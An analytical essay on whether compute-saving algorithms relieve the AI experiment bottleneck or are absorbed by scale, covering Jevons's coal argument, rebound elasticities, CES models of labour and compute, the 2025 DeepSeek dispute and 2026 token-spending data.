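# Jevons effects in AI research: do compute-saving methods relieve the experiment bottleneck or get absorbed by scale?

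## Rebound effects, experiment compute and the elasticity between labour and compute

Companies that build large AI models use computing power (compute) for research as well as for their products. Before a team changes how it trains an expensive model, it tests the change on smaller ones, and every test uses chips that could be doing something else. If AI systems come to do most of a researcher's thinking and coding, ideas may become plentiful while the chips to test them stay scarce. Progress could then go no faster than the experiments, a limit that writers on AI call the compute bottleneck.

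Methods that save compute might relieve the experiment bottleneck. Suppose a new method cuts the compute an experiment needs to a third. The company can run three times as many experiments on the same chips, or run the same number and move two thirds of the chips to other work. It can also keep the chips and the number of experiments the same and test on more capable models, because the model it hopes to build next has grown too. In that last case, the method still saves compute, but researchers get no more results than before.

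### Jevons's argument about coal

Economists have debated a similar question since the 1860s. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase its consumption. Many people in Britain expected better engines and furnaces to make up for a failing supply of coal, but Jevons wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that economical use of fuel means less use of it.

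Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the tons each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for a given yield of iron, profits rise and draw in new capital, the price of pig-iron falls, and demand for it grows. Eventually, Jevons argued, the additional furnaces burn more coal than the existing ones save. His example was Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its earlier level and total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Together, those figures imply that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Better furnaces alone probably don't explain that much growth, since railways and iron ships were also raising demand for iron. This before-and-after comparison also can't show how much coal Scotland would have burned with the old furnaces.

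Efficiency gains can also create new uses once they pass some threshold. Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, and so, in Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engines burned far less coal for the same work and spread to mines and mills. Similarly, an AI experiment that is too expensive to run uses no compute until more efficient methods make it affordable.

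Jevons limited his argument to coal used in industry. He excluded household fires because families who burned less at home would mostly leave the coal in the ground for later generations. He also allowed that the extra demand might not appear in the industry that made the saving, but he expected it to appear in others.

### Rebound and backfire

Economists measure the rebound effect as the percentage of an expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10. If its owner runs it a little more and uses up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, which the literature calls backfire or the Jevons paradox.

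Whether backfire occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose an experiment needs k units of compute at a price p per unit, so that it costs p·k, and let ε be the elasticity. The number of experiments a company wants is then proportional to (p·k)^(−ε). Total compute is k times that number, so if p is constant, it is proportional to k^(1−ε). When k falls, total compute falls if ε is below 1, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises if ε is above 1.

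A company that runs 100 experiments at 3 units of compute each uses 300 units. If the requirement drops to 1 unit per experiment, the expected saving is 200 units.

- With an elasticity of 0.5 the company runs 173 experiments on 173 units, and the rebound is 37%. (For a very small improvement it would be 50%, the figure Gillingham and colleagues attach to that elasticity.)
- With an elasticity of 1 it runs 300 experiments on the same 300 units as before, a rebound of exactly 100%.
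- With an elasticity of 1.5 it runs about 520 experiments on 520 units. That is backfire, with a rebound of 210%.

The threshold of 1 assumes that compute is the whole cost of an experiment. If half the cost is a researcher's time, a 1% saving in compute cuts the experiment's cost by only 0.5%, and backfire needs an elasticity above 2. Cheap AI labour would shrink labour's share of the cost and bring the threshold back towards 1, so backfire would be easier in the scenario that people worried about the compute bottleneck have in mind.

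Energy studies usually find a rebound well short of backfire. For petrol, driving and household electricity, Gillingham and colleagues put the direct rebound, the extra use of the improved product, at 5 to 40%, with most studies between 5 and 25%. Effects across a whole economy are larger and much harder to measure. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies and found that most put the economy-wide rebound at 50% or more, with a few above 100%. In their review, models of a similar efficiency gain produced a rebound of about 30% for the United Kingdom and more than 100% for Scotland, largely because Scotland sells a great deal of electricity to England and Wales, and a seller with a large outside market faces elastic demand.

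Researchers disagree about how rare backfire is. *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound*, the Breakthrough Institute's reply to Gillingham and colleagues, cites reports of backfire in China, India, Malaysia and Korea. Gillingham and colleagues find the least concrete evidence for the channel Jevons himself had in mind, in which efficiency makes the whole economy grow.

None of this automatically applies to AI. The research institute Epoch AI points out that more efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly has not. It warned against relying on the analogy when Microsoft's Satya Nadella and others invoked Jevons after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained models. Computing offers some suggestive cases. Sharma (2024), in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, notes that the energy use of Google's data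 centres grew 3.7 times between 2016 and 2022 despite constant efforts to make them efficient. But Google's business also grew over those years, and a rebound includes only the extra use caused by the efficiency gains.

### Kinds of compute, and effective compute

An AI company divides its chips among experiments, training and inference. Experiment compute, written K_res, goes into testing ideas. Training compute goes into the final models, and K_tra denotes the compute of the frontier run, the largest such run at a given time. Inference compute runs finished models for customers or the company's own staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI that improves AI, also treats these as separate inputs, any of which could run short while the others are ample.

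Inference matters here because AI labour itself runs on compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define research labour L as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the company's inference chips can run. A method that lets the same chips run three times as many copies triples the AI part of L. In the question of whether labour can substitute for compute, "compute" means K_res.

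Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how much less compute a given capability takes than it did with an earlier method. If A rises from 1 to 3, a model that needed 300 units of compute needs 100. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance in pre-training (the first and longest stage of training a language model) has fallen about threefold a year, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. The saving in the opening example is therefore roughly a typical year of progress.

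Effective compute here means physical compute multiplied by efficiency, A, so 1,000 units at an efficiency of 3 do what 3,000 units used to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses the term for the research work that AI models supply with a given stock of chips, which is closer to what Whitfill and Wu count as labour. Using a single number for A is a simplification because, as Whitfill and Wu note, an algorithm that suits a small model may be a poor one for a large model.

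### How far labour can replace compute

The usual way to put the bottleneck into numbers is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. An essay on AI research, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses it in this form:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ determines how well compute and labour can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

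This σ measures how a company's mix of inputs responds to their relative price, which makes it different from the price elasticity above. If wages double while the price of compute stays the same, a cost-minimising company with σ = 2 quadruples its compute per researcher, and one with σ = 0.5 raises it by about 40%. The inputs are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1, where ρ is negative.

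When labour and compute are complements, adding labour alone can raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative. The labour term then drops out of the formula, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ)·K. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's pace, which is 2^2.5, or about 6 times, at ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32 times, at ρ = −0.2.

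The formula also gives the pace on the way up, with compute fixed and equal weights:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 31.6 | none |

The ceiling is about 180 times higher at ρ = −0.1 than at ρ = −0.4, but with a hundred times the labour, the pace is only twice as high. It is therefore hard to distinguish these cases using data from a period when labour grew modestly. Forethought similarly objects that the economic estimates of ρ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but are applied to AI over several powers of ten. The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing.

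The assumption of equal weights needs more scrutiny than it gets, because the ceiling is sensitive to it. At ρ = −0.4, reducing the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 6 to about 20, and increasing it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4. Forethought nevertheless treats α, which sets the weights, as the less important parameter. A quoted ceiling therefore illustrates how the bottleneck works but is a poor forecast.

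Whitfill and Wu put the same kind of function inside an equation for the growth of algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K_res, L)^λ

F is the CES combination of compute and labour, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work when many people research in parallel. A value of φ below 1 means that each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. Forethought's ceilings on the pace of progress apply unchanged only if λ is 1; at λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on F becomes a ceiling of less than 6 on the pace. When σ is below 1 and K_res is fixed, F has an upper limit, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because a human research workforce of constant size could then already set off an explosion on its own.

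### Three things to count

This assumes that compute, K, is the right input to the formula, but researchers need compute only to run experiments. People debating Jevons effects in AI tend to conflate three quantities: the total compute in use, the number of experiments at a fixed level of capability, and the number of near-frontier experiments, each of which uses a fixed, sizeable fraction of the compute in the frontier run.

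For example, a company might have 1,000 units of research compute and a frontier run that also takes 1,000. If it tests each idea at 1% of the frontier run, or 10 units, it can run 100 tests at its current algorithmic efficiency, which then triples.

If the company keeps testing models of the same capability, each test takes only 3.3 units, and it can run 300. Forethought makes this point when it observes that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of experiments at a given capability. But if the company uses the gain to train a better frontier model, the training run still takes 1,000 units and produces a model that would have taken 3,000 under the old methods. A test at 1% of that run still takes 10 units, so the company can still run 100.

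Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as E = x·K_res/K_tra, where K_res is the compute available for research, K_tra is the compute of the frontier run, and x is how far researchers can scale down a test and still learn what they need. For tests at 1% of the frontier run, x = 100. Algorithmic efficiency cancels out of the expression because it multiplies the effective compute for research and for the frontier run by the same factor.

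Suppose the company also grows, with its research compute rising fourfold to 4,000 units and its frontier run eightfold to 8,000. A test at 1% of that scale then takes 80 units, so the company has enough research compute for 50 tests, half as many as at the start. The table compares this case with two other possible outcomes after efficiency triples.

| Case | Research compute | Frontier run | Tests at the original capability | Tests at 1% of the frontier run |
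|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Efficiency triples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Research compute also grows 4×, frontier run 8× | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Research compute grows 4×, frontier run unchanged | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Research compute halves, frontier run unchanged | 500 | 1,000 | 150 | 50 |

In both cases where research compute grows fourfold, the rebound is 550% if the efficiency gain caused all of that growth, a backfire of the kind Jevons claimed for Scottish iron. Yet near-frontier tests fall to 50 in one case and rise to 400 in the other. When research compute halves instead, the rebound is only 25%, but a company that needs near-frontier tests is as badly off as in the fourfold case where they fall to 50. Compute use can rise as the bottleneck eases or fall as it tightens, so proof of backfire would not settle whether efficient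 methods relieve it. The rebound figure is even less informative over short periods, because a company that keeps a fixed stock of chips busy has a rebound of 100% by arithmetic, whatever it runs on them.

The count does change the ceiling, which is the fastest pace unlimited labour could achieve and is proportional to K. Suppose ρ is −0.4 for the company whose research compute grew fourfold while its frontier run grew eightfold. If tests at the original capability are the input that matters, K is 12 times its starting value and the ceiling rises from about 6 times the starting pace to 68 times. If only near-frontier tests count, K halves and the ceiling falls below 3 times the starting pace. Estimates of σ also depend on this choice. Whitfill and Wu's are well above 1 when the input is raw compute and close to zero when it is near-frontier experiments.

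## The 2025 dispute over whether efficient models raise demand for compute

### DeepSeek and the January 2025 sell-off

In January 2025, investors had to decide how large a rebound to expect from more efficient AI. DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, had released a language model called V3 in December, and in January it released R1, which adds training in step-by-step reasoning to V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B and used about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models. That estimate covers only the training run, not the experiments DeepSeek's researchers ran to find their methods, and those experiments matter most for the experiment bottleneck.

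V3 was also cheap to run. DeepSeek spread the work efficiently over its chips and began each step before the previous one had finished, so that few sat idle. The Economist, in a briefing quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025), reported that DeepSeek would charge other firms less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for its Claude models.

Many investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, lost 17% of its market value on a single Monday, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026), a repost of a financial news report. Shares in energy companies that hoped to power new data centres lost more than $40 billion in value the same day, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*.

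Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite view. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on social media, predicting that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket". Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) describes the post as reassurance for investors after a competitor had undercut their companies. Nadella's prediction was about the use of AI, which can grow while demand for compute falls. If people use ten times as much AI and each use needs a twentieth of the compute, total compute halves.

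Others did make the stronger claim. Axios quoted the economist Nouriel Roubini, who expected the new models to "massively increase demand for AI compute", and energy analysts at Morgan Stanley, who also thought the paradox applied to the cost of compute.

Epoch AI responded to the episode with an essay arguing that algorithmic progress raises spending on compute. It treated DeepSeek's saving as part of a long trend, but the trend does not fully explain the saving. At a threefold improvement a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years, and Llama 3 405B had come out only five months before V3. Either DeepSeek had moved ahead of the trend or Meta had used an unusually large amount of compute for a model of that date. Epoch AI's broader point still holds, because AI companies had been finding large savings every year while also buying more chips.

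### Epoch AI's case for rising compute spending

Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with his analogy to energy. Gains in energy efficiency usually reduce total energy use, so someone who relies on the analogy should probably expect AI companies to buy fewer chips.

Epoch AI proposed a different test, based on whether AI is a gross substitute for the other things people buy or a gross complement to them. If AI is a gross substitute, companies shift spending towards it when its cost falls, and its share of GDP rises. If it is a gross complement, they get the AI they want for less money and spend the savings elsewhere.

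Suppose AI accounts for 0.6% of all spending and a new method cuts its cost to a third. AI's share rises to about 1.8% if the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is 2, but falls to about 0.35% if it is 0.5. This elasticity differs from σ, which describes labour and compute inside a research laboratory. While AI's share of spending is small, the elasticity of substitution almost equals the price elasticity of demand for AI, so Epoch AI's test has nearly the same threshold as backfire. The test therefore puts Nadella's claim in a form that data could settle, but doesn't itself show whether the claim is true.

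Epoch AI then described three ways in which algorithmic progress affects what companies do:

- **The performance effect.** A better algorithm produces a more capable model from the same compute. This makes large training runs more lucrative, and companies have a reason to make them larger still.
- **The access effect.** The compute needed for a given level of capability falls, so more companies and researchers can afford to reach it.
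- **The substitution effect.** Customers can afford more and better AI services. If those services are good replacements for other inputs, such as human labour, customers spend more on AI in total even though each unit costs less.

Epoch AI argued that spending would rise because of the performance and substitution effects. The strength of each effect depends on the method. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, mostly produces an access effect, because it makes existing capabilities cheaper without improving the best model. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations, by contrast, to improve models even at unprecedented scales, and so to encourage American companies to plan larger runs than before. One of these innovations, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory. The others change how a model uses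 "experts", parts of a network that each process only some of the text. DeepSeek added shared experts that process all of the text, and found a way to spread work evenly among the rest without an extra penalty during training.

The essay's main evidence was that during the deep learning era, the compute needed for a given result fell quickly while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI wrote that this contradicts the idea that algorithmic progress reduces spending.

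The spending record shows that efficiency gains don't prevent spending from rising. But like Jevons's figures for Scottish iron, it can't show that they caused the rise, because other things changed too. Companies also spent more because they found that larger models worked better, chips improved, and ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of customers. If those changes alone would have raised spending two-thousandfold, and efficiency gains halved the increase, the record would still show a thousandfold rise. The performance effect makes it plausible that efficiency pushed spending up, but the time series doesn't measure that effect.

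### Computing's share of the economy before and after 2000

Epoch AI also cited a precedent against its own conclusion. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, but the share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% by early 2025.

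By Epoch AI's test, computing was a gross substitute for other goods in its early decades and became a gross complement later. Epoch AI attributed the change to saturation. A person's first mobile phone adds to spending on computing, but a second is of little use because people can only use one at a time. In 1999, forty years of data suggested that cheaper computing always raises computing's share of the economy, but that stopped being true within two years.

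This precedent should be applied to algorithms with care because most of the fall in computing costs came from better hardware. When chips get cheaper, a constant budget buys far more computation, so computing's share of GDP can fall while the amount of computation rises sharply. If algorithms improve but chip prices stay the same, constant spending buys the same amount of compute, and lower spending buys less. An AI market that saturated as computing did after 2000 would therefore use less compute. In Epoch AI's own example, nearly everyone already has a good language model for routine tasks, so a method that halves the compute it needs will mainly reduce total computation.

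Whether AI follows this path depends on how capable it becomes. If deep learning stalls at roughly the level of chatbots, Epoch AI expects efficiency to reduce spending. If AI becomes able to do most remote work, spending on it has much further to rise. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware. Epoch AI argues that if AI could do all human work, companies would increase their spending on compute to at least roughly what they now pay in wages.

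That last step depends on an assumption about how much demand grows as prices fall. If AI does a job at a tenth of the wage and companies want the same amount of work, their spending on it is a tenth of the old wage bill, or 6% of GDP. That would still be ten times what they spent on computing hardware in 2025. To reach 60%, they would have to want ten times as much work when it is ten times cheaper, which is a price elasticity of 1. Epoch AI's case for a large increase in spending is therefore stronger than its case for a hundredfold one.

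### Whether demand for AI is elastic enough

The Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago that regularly polls economists, was sceptical of Nadella's appeal to Jevons. Its article is a commentary and reports no poll, so it doesn't show what most economists think. It stresses that the paradox occurs only if demand is highly price-elastic, and calls the idea that demand for AI will soar far enough "at best, questionable". It doesn't estimate the elasticity, so it is in effect arguing that those who invoke the paradox must supply the evidence.

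The article's other objection is that investors had valued large technology companies as if they would earn near-monopoly profits from AI, and DeepSeek showed that these companies would face cheap competitors. This could justify a fall in share prices even if Nadella was right that use would rise, since customers can buy far more of a product while its sellers earn less. Nvidia's fall and later recovery are therefore both poor evidence of what investors expected to happen to total demand for compute.

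### Token prices and spending in 2026

By late 2026, the two sides had nearly two more years of data, most of it on tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and developers usually pay per token.

Until the summer, these data mostly supported Nadella's view. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reported an analysis by the consultancy Bain. It found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which implies that spending nearly tripled. Bain's analysts attributed this to companies moving to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use more tokens per request.

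Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the same pattern "Jevons paradox in action". His evidence is less clear than Bain's. According to Rogelberg, the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index showed that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But a Greek summary of an Axios article, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), describes the same index as a measure of what tokens cost. If the index tracks the average price paid, its doubling meant that buyers had moved to more expensive models, and total spending could have risen or fallen.

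OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many providers through one service, published its own figures in November 2026. Lanz (2026), writing for the news site Decrypt, reported that weekly paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November. Spending rose 7.6-fold, and the average price per token fell by 83%. OpenRouter concluded that the Jevons paradox had held so far but had weakened.

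OpenRouter measures elasticity as the percentage rise in token use that goes with a 1% fall in the average price. Its estimate fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, token use was 39% higher than in the previous four, but spending hadn't grown. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero. That is misleading because the threshold for spending is 1, and at 1.2 lower prices still go with slightly higher spending.

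Ramp, a corporate card provider that sees what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, found a similar slowdown. Its customers' token spending rose 42% in July and only 1.5% over August and September combined. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke", though he added that the change might not be permanent. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that spending rose 1.65% from September to October while the price per token fell 21%.

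The table makes these figures comparable. The elasticity in the last column is the logarithm of the growth in tokens divided by the logarithm of the fall in price, and several other entries are also calculated from the reported figures. The Ramp row assumes that the 21% fall in price happened between September and October.

| Data and period | Tokens | Price per token | Spending | Implied elasticity |
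|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, December 2024 to December 2025 (Rogelberg) | 5.5× | −50% | 2.75× | 2.5 |
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 (Lanz) | 44× | −83% | 7.6× | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks against previous four (Lanz) | 1.39× | −28% | 1.0× | 1.0 |
| Ramp, September to October 2026 (Freedom Bunker) | 1.29× | −21% | 1.02× | 1.1 |

Glyman's word "broke" is too strong for an elasticity of about 1, at which customers spend everything they save on more tokens. The short-term figures are also noisy. According to UA.News' *Витрати на ШІ-токени зросли лише на 1,5% у серпні-вересні*, TechCrunch found that spending on Ramp grew by 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, over five times the increase from September to October. OpenRouter had also measured elasticities near 1 in December 2024 and November 2025, and both times the elasticity rose again after companies launched new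 models.

Glyman's explanation for the slowdown resembles Epoch AI's account of saturation. He argued that better models are worth a great deal until they are good enough for a job, and much less after that. Accounting may not need anything smarter than the models companies already have. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Axios that companies can now do a lot of work with fairly cheap models, and that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending most. That makes the slowdown harder to dismiss as temporary, because these companies have already looked hardest for uses for AI, whereas inexperienced users might still find more.

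Epoch AI's essay suggests that demand could escape saturation if AI replaces human labour. Ramp's economists looked for signs of this in companies' token use by day of the week, reasoning that autonomous agents would keep working at weekends. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. Most AI use at these companies apparently still begins with an employee at work. AI may still be replacing labour, since an agent started by one employee may do a job that another person used to do. But the figures don't support the idea that autonomous agents had already created almost unlimited demand.

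### Why these elasticities are not demand curves

A price elasticity of demand describes how much more people would buy if the price fell and nothing else changed. But in the AI market of 2026, companies also released better models and new agents, customers joined the platforms, and buyers learned which tasks needed an expensive model. OpenRouter attributes part of the surge in early 2026 to agents that could do coding tasks more autonomously.

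These changes can greatly affect the measured elasticity. Suppose the true elasticity is always 0.8, so that a price cut on its own reduces spending, and the price falls by a fifth each quarter. In one quarter, new agents arrive that would have multiplied token use by 2.85 even at the old price. With the price cut, use is multiplied by 3.4, and the measured elasticity is 5.5. In a later quarter, use would have grown by only 9% at the old price but grows by 30% with the price cut, and the measured elasticity is 1.2. OpenRouter's decline from 5.5 to 1.2 could therefore have occurred even if customers' sensitivity to price never changed and was always too low for backfire.

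Anthropic's sales are a real case of the same difficulty. Tunguz (2026) notes in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% when its model Opus 4.5 cut the cost of a task in November 2025, and infers an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also better than its predecessor, so some customers would have bought more of it even at the old cost, and we can't tell from the sales figures how many.

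The average price is also a problem because it depends on which models customers choose. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens at $10 per million, then moves 60 million of them to a model that costs $1 per million. Its average price falls by 54%, although no seller has cut a price and its token use hasn't changed. An analyst who treats the fall as a price cut will find an elasticity of zero. Kharazian reports that companies were sending some of their work to cheaper models and limiting employees' spending.

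The elasticity estimate depends on the choice of price index. Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp's customers from an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43% fall in price. Spending rose 4.7-fold over the same period, and dividing spending by tokens gives a price fall of 58% and an elasticity of 2.8. Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price captures all activity.

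A temporary discount comes closer to an experiment, because the price changes while the model stays the same. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI sold two of its models, Terra and Luna, at a large discount. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, published by OpenRouter, reports that daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, a related model that stayed at its list price. Customers clearly respond to the price of a model. But most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies, so much of the extra use was work that would otherwise have gone to competitors. Price elasticity is usually much higher for one model than for AI as a whole, because customers can switch between models.

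Comparisons between models are no easier to interpret. Tunguz (2025), using OpenRouter's data for that year, reported that even drastic differences in cost didn't fully shift demand from one model to another. Expensive models keep their customers partly because they are better, so we can infer little from this about how total demand would change if all models became cheaper together. Customers also need time to respond. A company can switch models in an afternoon but may take a year to build a product that cheap tokens make possible, and a four-week measurement will miss the demand from that product.

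OpenRouter's figures leave out free models, subscriptions and customers who buy directly from AI companies. Ramp's leave out many large contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, which, according to Tunguz, bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Because 1% of companies account for 80% of business spending on tokens, a policy change at a few of them can move the total.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that rapid growth in customers' spending on tokens ended in autumn 2026. The evidence doesn't show whether lower prices alone raised or reduced that spending, then or earlier in the year.

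### Tokens, spending and physical compute

Jevons's claim was about tons of coal, and the equivalent for AI is physical compute. Neither the number of tokens nor customer spending measures this. Physical compute is the number of tokens times the compute each one needs. Spending is the number of tokens times the price of each, which can change independently of the compute per token because it also includes the seller's margin and the cost of chips.

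In OpenRouter's latest four weeks, token use rose 39%, the price per token fell 28% and spending stayed the same. The effect on compute depends on why the price fell. If the whole price cut came from more efficient models, and chip costs and margins didn't change, compute per token also fell 28% and total compute was constant, a rebound of 100%. If sellers cut their margins instead and the models needed as much compute as before, total compute rose 39%, but none of that increase was a rebound because there was no efficiency gain.

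Prices probably fell in 2026 both because developers made models cheaper to run and because OpenAI and Anthropic competed for customers. In September OpenAI halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic also made substantial cuts. Kharazian named this competition as one cause of the slowdown in spending and noted that customers were still using more AI.

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that token prices fell during the year while the cost of renting Nvidia's processors rose. Tunguz puts the increase in rents at 48% over twelve months. If rents rise 48% and token prices fall 43%, a seller must cut the compute behind each token by 61% to keep the same percentage margin on compute. Tunguz writes that sellers shrank their models, reused earlier answers and sent easy questions to smaller models, and that each of these lowers the cost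 of a token faster than rents rise. But he also asks whether the gap between rents and token prices will keep squeezing sellers' margins. According to the Greek summary, Axios's view is that the business was becoming less and less profitable. Without figures for compute per token, outsiders can't tell whether it fell by as much as 61%.

Higher rents help settle part of the 2025 dispute. Data-centre companies added a great deal of capacity over these two years, and JPMorgan estimated global capital spending on AI at $900 billion for 2026. Rents would have fallen if demand for compute had shrunk or grown more slowly than supply. Fortune (2026) puts the capital going into AI compute at roughly 2% of GDP a year, about twice Epoch AI's figure for computing's peak share in 2000, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things.

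The investors who expected efficient models to leave little demand for Nvidia's chips were wrong, at least until late 2026. Nadella and Epoch AI correctly predicted that demand would rise, but that doesn't prove efficiency caused the increase. Much of the investment was also a bet on future demand. By late November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 48% from their October record as investors again questioned whether that demand would appear.

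### The missing question about experiments

The dispute was about whether the world would spend more on compute. Investors needed to know that to value Nvidia, but the answer would not show whether researchers would get more compute for experiments. The token data cover finished models serving paying customers and don't measure K_res, the compute that AI companies use to test ideas.

Rising demand can even make researchers worse off. Suppose a laboratory rents chips on a fixed budget that pays for 100 tests, each using 1% of the compute of the frontier run. Algorithmic efficiency then triples, and rents rise by 48% because customers want more AI. The budget now buys 32% less compute. The laboratory can still run about 200 tests at the original capability, twice as many as before. But if the frontier run uses as much compute as it did before, the laboratory can afford only 68 tests at 1% of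 that scale. A company that owns its chips faces a similar pressure, because each chip it keeps for research could earn more from customers than it could have a year earlier.

Epoch AI's three effects also have different consequences for research. The access effect makes it cheaper to experiment on models of a given capability. Axios similarly suggested in January 2025 that cheaper compute could bring many more companies and research departments into the field. The performance effect gives the leading companies a reason to enlarge their training runs, which makes each near-frontier experiment larger too. The substitution effect makes chips more valuable for serving customers. All three could raise total spending on compute, as Epoch AI predicted, but the number of useful experiments could still rise or fall.

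## The case that efficiency gains make experiments more plentiful

In his Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson argues that the scarce input to AI research is experiments rather than compute itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of experiments researchers can run at a fixed level of capability. Sceptics assume that an essential input stays fixed while AI labour multiplies. Davidson replies that the number of experiments grows too, because the algorithms that let AI researchers run on less compute also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

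Suppose a company spends 1,000 units of compute on experiments that need 10 units each, and another 1,000 on running AI researchers that need 1 unit each. It can run 100 experiments and 1,000 researchers, or ten researchers per experiment. If only the researchers come to need half as much compute, there will be twenty per experiment, and many will be waiting for results. If the experiments also need half as much, the company can run 200 experiments and 2,000 researchers, which is still ten per experiment. The experiment bottleneck then doesn't tighten, even if extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments.

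### The research equation with fixed compute

Davidson made this argument more precise in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum where Whitfill and Wu had posted an early version of their paper. The discussion started from the research equation of Whitfill and Wu:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K_res, L)^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g:

g = θ·A^(φ−1)·F^λ

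Progress accelerates if g, the growth rate of A, rises as A rises. Because θ is constant, whether this happens depends on the other two terms. If φ is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 34% with research effort F held fixed. If λ is 0.8, doubling F raises the growth rate by 74%.

Better algorithms also increase F, because they let a company run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that an AI can fully replace a human researcher, and they write labour as L = H + A·K_inf/c. H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the effective compute that one AI copy needs. When A doubles, the number of copies doubles. Eventually H becomes negligible compared with the number of copies, and L grows in proportion to A.

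They then hold the number of chips constant and ask when growth in A becomes explosive. The answer depends on σ.

If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling. Once F is near it, only A^(φ−1) still changes, so the growth rate rises only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

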